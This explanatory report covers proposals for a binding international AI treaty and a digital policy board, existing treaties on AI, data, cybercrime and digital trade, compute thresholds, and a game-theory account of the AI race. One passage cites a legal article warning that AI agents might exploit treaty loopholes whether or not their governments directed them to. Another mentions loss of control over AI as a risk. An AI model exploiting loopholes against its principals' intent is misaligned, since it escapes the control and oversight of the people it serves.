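# Proposals for an International AI Treaty and for a Global Body on Digital Policy

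## What makes an international agreement binding?

Under an international AI treaty, states would accept legal duties over how they, and the companies they regulate, develop or use artificial intelligence. No worldwide AI treaty exists. Proposals range from a convention of shared principles to a ban on work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. A separate proposal, the Digital Stability Board, would coordinate national rules on data, privacy, competition and consumer protection, following a model from financial regulation. Supporters of either a treaty or the board must decide how firmly states should commit themselves, and the law of treaties determines what a binding commitment involves.

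A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, sets the general rules for treaties. It covers such agreements whatever they are called, so a "convention" and a "protocol" can both be treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the states must have intended to create legal rights and duties. A state that has not consented to a treaty is not bound by its rules unless they later become customary law (the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty). Fifty governments could therefore agree on a strict limit to AI training without binding another country that had the largest data centres.

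### From negotiation to withdrawal

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, is a recent example of how an agreement becomes binding. Governments adopted its text on 19 June 2023 after nearly two decades of talks. Adoption only fixes the wording. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must agree to the text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Some negotiations instead require consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision.

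Signature comes next, but for most major treaties it does not yet bind the state. It shows that the government intends to continue, and it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it either joins or makes clear that it will not. Ratification expresses the state's consent to be bound. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home (in the United States, from two thirds of the senators present) and to pass any legislation the treaty requires. A state that missed the signing period can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratifying.

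A treaty enters into force once the conditions its drafters set are met. The High Seas Treaty, officially abbreviated BBNJ, required sixty ratifications followed by a 120-day wait. Palau ratified first, in January 2024, and the sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025, according to *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025) from IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. The treaty had 83 parties and 145 signatories when it took effect on 17 January 2026, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026), so at least 62 signatories had not become parties and had no duty to carry it out. Drafters can also require ratification by particular states. If an AI treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, smaller countries would not be bound without them, but either power could prevent the treaty from ever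 entering into force.

A state can sometimes join a treaty on altered terms by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. The default rules allow a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or it conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose. The High Seas Treaty forbids reservations and exceptions except those it expressly permits. The United Nations' *Law of the Sea* status list includes such exceptions by Belgium, Denmark, France and the European Union for marine genetic resources collected before the treaty took effect. An AI treaty would raise much the same question about whether states could exclude models that companies had already trained.

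Amending a treaty tends to take longer than people outside the field expect. By default, an amendment to a treaty with many parties binds only those that accept it, so members can end up bound by different versions. An amendment to the High Seas Treaty takes effect only after two thirds of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those parties. The parties' regular conference can change the treaty's annexes through a shorter procedure. In an AI treaty, a numerical limit on training would probably belong in such an annex, since the number would need frequent revision.

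A party may withdraw from a treaty according to the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. In a treaty that paused AI development, the notice period would be one of the most important clauses, because the other parties would have only that long to respond before the departing state could lawfully resume development. A party may also withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but this exception is narrow. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, which would be hard to argue about rapid progress in AI.

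### What follows from a breach

A state cannot excuse a breach by citing its domestic law. The other parties' options depend first on how serious the breach is. The United Nations convention on treaties defines a material breach as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty, or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. After a material breach of a two-party treaty, the other party may suspend or end it. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others may end it or collectively suspend it only by unanimous agreement, although a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

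One exception is important for arms control, and probably for AI. If a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own performance. A cap on AI development would plausibly fit this description, because each state would hold back on the understanding that its rivals were doing the same. If one state cheated, the others could then lawfully stop complying, which would protect them but would not preserve the cap.

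A second body of rules applies to breaches of international law in general. Under *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, the state at fault must stop the breach and make full reparation. That can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or acknowledging the wrong. Restoration would be hard to verify for a forbidden AI model, since deleting one copy does not prove that no other exists. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which means temporarily withholding something it owes the violator. It must normally first call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. No international police force enforces these rules, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states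 that have accepted its jurisdiction.

The same articles create a difficulty specific to AI because private companies do most of the development. A company's conduct counts as the state's own only in limited cases, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A promise by governments not to train a certain kind of model would therefore not cover most developers. The treaty would have to require each state to prevent such training on its territory and to pass laws to do so. A state with that obligation would breach it if the training took place.

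### Soft law, and binding texts that do little

Most of what governments have agreed about AI is soft law: declarations, principles and pledges that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to comply. The distinction between soft law and treaties is not always clear. The International Law Commission was drafting guidance on it in 2026, and Fife (2026), chair of the drafting committee, presented the first five draft conclusions in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended, judged case by case. A clause stating that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, but other provisions can contradict it. The label alone does not determine whether a text is binding. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding as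 a binding treaty.

An agreement's legal force does not reliably indicate how much it changes behaviour. The High Seas Treaty is binding, but it requires each party to take the necessary measures "as appropriate" and to report on its own performance. The committee that reviews compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Exemptions can also weaken an agreement. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. States often accept binding agreements because the obligations are mild, and a government that refuses intrusive inspection may still sign a general principle.

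An AI treaty would be most vulnerable on verification, the methods by which parties check on one another. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), notes that monitoring intrusive enough to reassure rivals may also reveal secrets. It also raises a newer concern, that AI agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty whether or not their governments told them to. It proposes building state-operated agents that refuse any instruction that would violate a designated treaty. That would help only if the other parties could confirm that a state's agents were built this way, which raises the same inspection problem.

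Non-binding standards can be widely followed when ignoring them has serious consequences. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards that are not based on a treaty. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow them, partly because the body publishes a list of countries that fall short, and banks then treat those countries as risky. The articles on state responsibility are not a treaty either, but international courts regularly rely on them. Non-binding texts can also become binding over time, as parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights did when they became customary law. Soft law provides no legal remedy, however, so if a government drops a voluntary AI pledge, nobody can demand reparation.

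### Framework conventions, forums and agencies

Under a framework convention, states first conclude a treaty that sets out principles and institutions, then add protocols with specific duties. According to the United Nations guide, this method simplifies and speeds up treaty-making. The guide's example is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which was followed by the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can join the convention without accepting the duties in its protocols. The United States, for example, ratified the 1992 framework convention on climate change but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for rich countries. A framework convention on AI would let governments begin before they agreed on limits, but they might never reach that agreement.

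Proposals also differ in what they would set up. The simplest treaty creates only a duty, such as a promise not to build a certain weapon. Many treaties add a forum where the parties meet, review progress and negotiate further. The United Nations has scheduled the first meeting of the High Seas Treaty's forum for 11 to 22 January 2027, about a year after the treaty took effect. An agency is more ambitious, with its own staff, budget and powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

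A forum does not need a treaty. The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution, and the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states without any obligation. There was not much agreement on the hardest subject, AI as a danger to peace or security. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, found that governments' statements at the session offered very little on where states might deal with that danger.

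### Frontier models and computing power

Many AI treaty proposals focus on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. A frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026, and capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so most draft limits use compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that should carry extra duties.

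For most language models, a short formula gives the approximate size of a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold.

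An outsider can estimate the same figure from the hardware. A leading AI chip of that period could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs achieved perhaps 40% of that maximum. At that rate, 16,000 chips would need just under ten weeks to do that much computation. Someone who knows how many chips a data centre holds, and how long they ran, can therefore work out the largest training run its owner could have done there. This is much of why compute appeals to treaty drafters. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, whereas advanced chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and only a handful of companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features.

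Compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do. The formula covers the main training run but leaves out later training and the compute a model uses when it works on a problem at length. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for the same ability each year, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover.

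### A treaty on AI and a board for digital policy

The proposed Digital Stability Board could begin without a treaty or any ratification. It would deal with the everyday regulation of the digital economy, where national authorities already exist and their rules conflict across borders. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation, and whose standards have no legal force. The digital version would succeed to the extent that national regulators chose to adopt its standards.

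The stricter versions of an AI treaty have a different task. They would require a few powerful states to give up something that each believes its rivals want, and to accept proof that the others had done so. Voluntary coordination among regulators would not stop a government that was determined to carry out a training run. A ban on superintelligence would leave open whether a company in one country may store the personal data of customers in another.

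## What do existing treaties on AI, data, cybercrime and digital trade achieve?

Governments have made treaties on digital matters since 1981, when the Council of Europe opened one on personal data for signature. Later agreements cover cybercrime and, since 2024, AI. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have spent years negotiating rules for digital trade. Many countries have copied parts of these texts into national law, but governments have been slow to ratify the newer agreements.

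### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a framework convention on AI and its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. All its members, the EU and other states including the United States, Japan, Israel and Argentina took part in the drafting, but China did not.

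The convention sets out seven principles for activities throughout the life of an AI system: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. These are too general to settle many disputes alone. The duties towards people affected by a system are more specific. If a welfare agency uses AI to decide who receives a benefit, the state must ensure that the agency documents the system and gives rejected applicants enough information to challenge both the decision and the use of AI. Applicants must also be able to complain to a competent authority. If the agency runs a chatbot, users must be told that they are not talking to a human. However, the general duty to provide remedies applies only as far as a state's other international obligations require them, and only in ways consistent with its domestic legal system.

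Parties must also repeatedly assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and act to prevent or reduce the harm they identify. Each party must consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. The convention itself does not ban any use of AI, and it has no compute threshold or licensing system for powerful models.

These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each state can either apply the convention's provisions or take other measures that serve its purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* record includes declarations by Norway, Ukraine and the EU on this choice. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take unspecified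 "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, so the convention probably adds little for companies that sell AI there. A bank customer in Ukraine who loses a loan because of an AI system would depend for protection on whatever measures Ukraine adopts.

The exemptions matter more for advanced AI. Activities covered by the national-security exemption must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but national defence falls outside the convention altogether. Research and development is also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a frontier model would therefore face few duties under the convention before release, and a military laboratory would face none.

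A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor how well parties meet their obligations. It can hold public hearings and make recommendations but will have no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and have its own independent oversight body. National regulators and courts would therefore do most of the enforcement.

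The convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. The Dutch record for October 2026 lists the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Ukraine. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe lists no further ratification for November. Because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Even if all three came in December 2026, it would take effect in April 2027 at the earliest.

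Ratification of the AI convention has been slow but not exceptionally so. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty had the same conditions for entering into force and took 28 months to collect five ratifications, while the AI convention had two after 27 months. Fourteen other Council of Europe members have signed the AI convention, so a few parliaments could quickly supply the missing ratifications. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, because EU law will bind them to an agreement that the Union has concluded.

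### Personal data: a treaty and its stalled update

The older regimes differ in what they require and in how they respond when a party fails to comply.

| Agreement | Main duties | Membership | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 on personal data (1981) | Handle data fairly and for stated purposes; let people see and correct their records | 55 parties in 2025 | A committee of the parties can give opinions |
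| Convention 108+ (2018 update) | Also report serious data breaches and give people rights over automated decisions | 34 of the 38 ratifications needed | A stronger committee would review each party |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Criminalise hacking and related offences; preserve and share electronic evidence | 84 parties | A committee reviews practice; parties consult |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Similar duties, with evidence-sharing for other serious crimes | 96 signatories; 3 of the 40 ratifications needed | Peer review; an international court, unless a party opts out |
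| WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce (2024 text) | Recognise electronic signatures; charge no customs duties on electronic transmissions | About 70 sponsors; WTO members must agree by consensus | WTO dispute settlement, once part of WTO law |

Nine of the 55 parties to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, are not members of the Council, among them Argentina, Mexico, Morocco and Senegal. The EU's 1995 data protection directive built on the convention's principles. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, the European Commission considers whether a country has joined the convention when deciding if personal data may flow freely there. This gives governments outside Europe a commercial reason to join.

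The 2018 update, known as Convention 108+, shows how the conditions for entry into force can delay a treaty with broad support. At first, every party to the original convention had to ratify the update, so any one of them could block it. After five years, 38 ratifications became enough to bring it into force for the states that had ratified. Moldova became the 34th in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Council's lists for September to November 2026 add no further ratifications.

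Most of the governments holding up the update are EU members that already apply the GDPR, not opponents of data protection. In July 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's record for the *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* listed seven EU countries that had signed but not ratified it: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Ratification by any four of them would be enough to bring it into force. Because of the GDPR, ratification would change little in these countries and probably ranks low among their parliaments' priorities.

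The delay affects enforcement. Convention 108+ gives a Council of Europe committee new functions, including assessing a country's law before it joins and reviewing existing parties. The committee cannot take these on until the update enters into force, even though Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they will apply the new rules provisionally.

### Two conventions on cybercrime

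The Budapest Convention addresses the problem that evidence of a crime in one country is often stored on a server in another. Parties must criminalise acts such as illegal access to computers, interference with data and computer fraud, so that both countries recognise the offence. They must also give their police powers to preserve and obtain electronic evidence. Each party runs a contact point that operates 24 hours a day. An investigator can ask it to have data preserved before someone deletes them, then formally request the contents.

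Membership of the Convention on Cybercrime is still growing. Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Seychelles and Kazakhstan followed in September and October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* record, which brings the total to 84. Even this treaty has been hard to update. Its Second Additional Protocol would let investigators request some data directly from companies in other countries. By the end of 2025, the protocol had 52 signatures but only two of the five ratifications it needed, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, a summary by a civil-society project. Hungary ratified it in February 2026.

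Russia never joined the Budapest Convention, arguing that its duties to cooperate on cross-border investigations violate Russian sovereignty. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, found that position hypocritical because Russia shelters ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals. According to the legal forum Just Security, Russia sponsored the 2019 UN resolution that began work on a rival treaty. Russia wanted the new convention to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the resulting convention covers offences such as hacking and fraud, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. Russia plans to ratify the convention only with reservations.

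The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Its duties resemble those of the Budapest Convention. CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* lists standards for electronic evidence, a set of offences and a round-the-clock cooperation network. Governments may also use the convention to exchange electronic evidence of any serious crime, even one that doesn't involve a computer. The convention defines a serious crime as one punishable by at least four years in prison.

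Much of the human-rights objection concerns that wider scope. For example, a government that punishes criticism of its leader with five years in prison could open a case against an exiled journalist and ask the country that hosts the journalist's email account for the messages. The convention allows that country to refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for political opinions, or if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. But these safeguards leave the decision to the government that receives the request, and a government that also jails its critics has little reason to refuse.

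Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that the convention would strengthen abusive governments when more of them are pursuing their critics abroad. It also said journalists and security researchers were at risk. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, more than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, said the proposed treaty could be misused for repression at home and abroad.

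Supporters answer that the existing arrangements are no longer adequate for today's crime. *Unlimited Evidence Gathering*, from the German technology site heise, reported that Denmark's justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, defended the EU's decision to sign by citing online fraud, large-scale hacking and the sexual abuse of children. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, noted that many signatories saw a chance to improve international cooperation. Countries with few bilateral agreements on evidence benefit most from this. The exiled journalist would still be in danger, so the convention's value will depend on how often governments use their right to refuse.

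Critics also worry about a the possible expansion of the UN cybercrime convention through a protocol on further crimes. Governments agreed to start negotiating the protocol within two years of the convention's adoption, and the UN has scheduled a meeting on it for January 2027. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) describes the meeting as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on procedural rules for the conference that will oversee the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports disputes over whether civil-society groups could speak and whether participants could refer to the situation in a particular country. A ban on naming countries would make it very hard to present evidence of abuse.

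Signatures have come much faster than ratifications. The convention drew 72 signatories when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025, and the Global Initiative predicted that the required 40 ratifications would not take long. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* record shows that 13 more states, including India, Indonesia and the Netherlands, signed within four days in September 2026. The signing period closes on 31 December 2026. In early December, Propp counted 96 signatories, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two thirds of EU members, but only three ratifications. The United States had not signed.

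Three states have ratified the UN Cybercrime Convention: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The Dutch Treaty Database lists their terms. All three opted out, as the convention allows, of the clause that lets a dispute go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation and arbitration fail. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, because it considers them contrary to Islamic law, its national legislation and its social values. The remaining check is a periodic review by the parties' conference, a process that Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* describes as cooperative and non-punitive. If Russia joined, a critic could raise its conduct at the conference, but the conference could not compel Russia to hand over evidence.

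### Digital trade at the WTO

The WTO talks concern the practicalities of buying and selling online. Since 1998, members have repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software or films. India, South Africa and some other developing countries have questioned the promise because it may cost them tax revenue. At their 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi, ministers extended it only until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

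A separate group of members began negotiating fuller rules in 2019. Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, published a text in July 2024. It would have parties recognise electronic signatures and contracts, accept trade documents in digital form, protect online consumers and keep a legal framework for personal data. It would also make the ban on customs duties a treaty obligation among them. The text leaves out the subjects on which governments disagree most: guarantees for cross-border data flows, limits on laws that force companies to store data locally, and protection of software source code from compulsory disclosure. The United States withdrew its support for proposals on all three in October 2023 and did not endorse the final text.

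In late 2024 about 70 members asked the WTO to add the text to its body of law. Adding it requires consensus among all members, and India was among those that objected. India holds that groups of members should not write new WTO rules, on electronic commerce or any other subject, without a mandate from the whole membership.

If the agreement became WTO law, it would have stronger enforcement on paper than any of the conventions on data, cybercrime or AI. A WTO panel can rule on a complaint, and the winning country may eventually impose trade sanctions. Since December 2019, however, the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a losing government can often avoid a final ruling by appealing. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves instead.

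### Do the treaties give national laws a common model?

Supporters of such treaties argue that they also influence countries that do not join. A treaty gives lawmakers a ready-made text, so national rules can converge even where a government never ratifies. The best evidence comes from cybercrime. The Council of Europe calculated that 134 states had laws criminalising computer offences in line with the Budapest Convention by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. The convention had 81 parties in January 2026, so at least 53 states had brought their laws into line without joining. According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, more than 164 countries have used the convention as a guideline, checklist or model law.

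China, Russia and India all stayed out of the Budapest Convention, yet they have signed a UN convention with much of the same content. A commentary on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh acknowledges that the UN text reproduces or improves the Budapest Convention's main norms.

The figures are limited evidence of the convention's effect, because the Council of Europe is measuring its own influence and many countries would have outlawed hacking between 2013 and 2025 without any treaty. At a meeting, the convention's committee also credited much of the progress on access to evidence and cooperation to training and other support that a Council of Europe office provided alongside the treaty. The count of 134 covers criminal offences and does not show how many states adopted the convention's safeguards on police powers. A government can copy the offences and leave out the safeguards,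 which is close to what critics of the UN convention fear.

In a smaller example, the data protection treaty Convention 108+ changed Monaco's law even though it was not in force. On 3 December 2024, Monaco passed one law to approve the treaty and another to bring its domestic rules up to the new standard, the local outlet NEWS.MC reported. But Monaco also had reason to follow European rules regardless of the treaty, because it does most of its business with EU countries.

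With AI, domestic law has so far largely shaped the treaty, rather than the reverse. The EU adopted its AI Act before it signed the convention. On the day of the signing, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the Act was "going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. Seven other signatories, including Ukraine and Bosnia and Herzegovina, are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the Act on joining. New AI laws in those countries would therefore be weak evidence of the convention's effect. Legal changes in Canada, Japan or Uruguay after ratification would be better evidence.

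States can also base their laws on a common model that is not a treaty. In 1996 the UN's commission on trade law published a non-binding model law on electronic commerce, and more than 80 states have since passed legislation based on it or influenced by it. If the aim is to harmonise national rules, a well-drafted non-binding text with technical support may achieve much of what a treaty would, without years of waiting for ratifications.

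### The objection that treaties bind only the willing

Although treaties influence legislation, another criticism is that these agreements mostly bind governments that already intended to comply. Police cannot use the Budapest Convention to compel cooperation from Russia, where many ransomware groups operate. The first states to ratify the UN convention opted out of its court, and the AI convention exempts defence and security work, where governments least want outside limits.

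Governments that are willing to cooperate still need rules. Two countries that both want to catch a fraudster need compatible offences, contacts available at any hour and a lawful way to transfer evidence. The Budapest Convention provides these whether or not Russia takes part. The group of willing states can also grow. Kazakhstan, a close partner of Russia, signed the UN cybercrime convention on the day it opened for signature and joined the Budapest Convention a year later.

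This reply is convincing for cybercrime because each new member makes investigations easier for the others. It is weaker for the AI convention. A state gains little when another state assesses the risks of its own welfare software, so governments have less reason to join quickly or press others to do so. The reply mostly fails for a cap on the training of frontier models because members would give up their own development and still be exposed to whatever a non-member built.

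## Why do some want a binding AI treaty instead of voluntary pledges?

Supporters of a binding treaty point out that a country that limits AI at home is still exposed to what companies build elsewhere, and has no legal claim against anyone who breaks a voluntary pledge. They argue that AI's harms cross borders, that each developer gains by moving first, that lax rules in one country undercut strict rules in another, and that companies and governments drop their pledges once these go against their interests. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

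### Harms and rules across borders

Early in 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised fake images, and governments responded one at a time. Indonesia blocked the chatbot, while other countries acted later or under different laws. In March, Cyrus Hodes pointed out in Just Security that no government could act on behalf of another, so Grok could keep producing such images for users in some countries. Police can use the Budapest Convention's contact points in a cybercrime case, but Hodes found no similar channel for other urgent harms from AI.

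The Grok case is a better argument for coordination than for a treaty, because a government could block the chatbot for its own population. But blocking an AI model would not protect people from a pathogen that someone designs with it on another continent. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

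Governments have not settled who would compensate the victims of a cross-border disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines vaccine injury schemes and the rules on nuclear accidents as possible models. It suggests strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault, and compensation funds with many contributors. The article acknowledges that such a scheme needs collective action, which is hard to organise during an arms race.

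If one country alone requires six months of testing before an AI model is released, its companies reach the market later than foreign rivals, and some may move their work abroad. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog concludes that no single state or industry group can close the gap that national rules and company pledges leave. The European Union is a partial exception because its AI Act applies to what companies sell in Europe, wherever they are based, and few want to lose that market. But the EU has much less influence over a model that an American or Chinese company trains and uses only inside its own laboratories.

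Even some leaders who favour oversight want their countries to compete in AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for independent audits of AI models. He also acknowledged a global race to develop frontier models and said that France intended to take part, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

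### The race as a repeated game

Game theorists would call this race a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the outcome where neither cheats to the one where both do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either restraint or racing. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
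| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The usual labels are T for the temptation to cheat (5), R for the reward of mutual restraint (3), P for the punishment of mutual racing (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" (0).

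Repetition can change the outcome, because a developer that cheats today may pay for it later. Let d be the weight that each side puts on the next round compared with the present one, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose both begin with restraint, and either will race forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. A developer that never cheats receives R in every round, which adds up to:

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

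Now suppose that cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds. The cheater receives T in each of those rounds and P in every round afterwards:

T(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d) + P dᵏ / (1 − d)

Restraint lasts if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), which rearranges to:

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If d is 0.9, then 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, so cooperation holds if detection takes six rounds but fails if it takes seven. Permanent restraint is worth a total of 30, while cheating is worth about 28.7 if it stays hidden for six rounds and about 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven. If a round were a month, a developer that could conceal a project for seven months would gain by cheating. A large training run can take less than half that time.

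A pledge changes little in this calculation except that breaking it would be embarrassing. A treaty could shorten the lag by giving each side the right to inspect the other. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors inside laboratories would be enough. A treaty could also make cheating less profitable, for example by controlling chips to slow down a secret project. If that lowered T from 5 to 4, the threshold would drop to one third and cooperation would survive a lag of ten rounds. But a treaty without inspections or penalties would change the developers' incentives about as little as a pledge does.

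Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), by Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the model above, this is true only if each side can detect cheating quickly enough. Even then, mutual racing is also stable, because neither side gains by stopping alone. The two governments would still need a way to move together from racing to restraint, such as a treaty.

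The model assumes two equal players, whereas the real race involves several companies and governments, some far ahead of others. It also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm, although a mistaken accusation would end cooperation forever under its rules. More seriously, it assumes that the game always continues. A developer that gained a decisive lead before being detected might never face the punishment. A government that expects the next year to settle the race will give later rounds little weight, and even at d = 0.8, cooperation fails at a lag of four.

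People also disagree about the payoffs. If a racing developer is likely to lose control of what it builds, winning may be worth less than mutual restraint. If T were 2 instead of 5, neither side would want to cheat on a partner it trusted, and an agreement would mainly need to reassure each side that the other would hold back. People who disagree about a treaty often implicitly disagree about the value of T.

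### What became of the pledges

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable AI models. They agreed to identify shared risks and to keep meeting. The declaration set no limit on AI development, so signatories could do little that would violate it.

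At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and publish a framework for staying below it before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its own threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The Seoul commitments therefore led companies to publish frameworks, most of them for the first time, but eight of the 20 companies missed the deadline.

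Each company also set its own threshold and could rewrite it without anyone's permission. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to confirm first that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The prisoner's dilemma predicts much the same behaviour.

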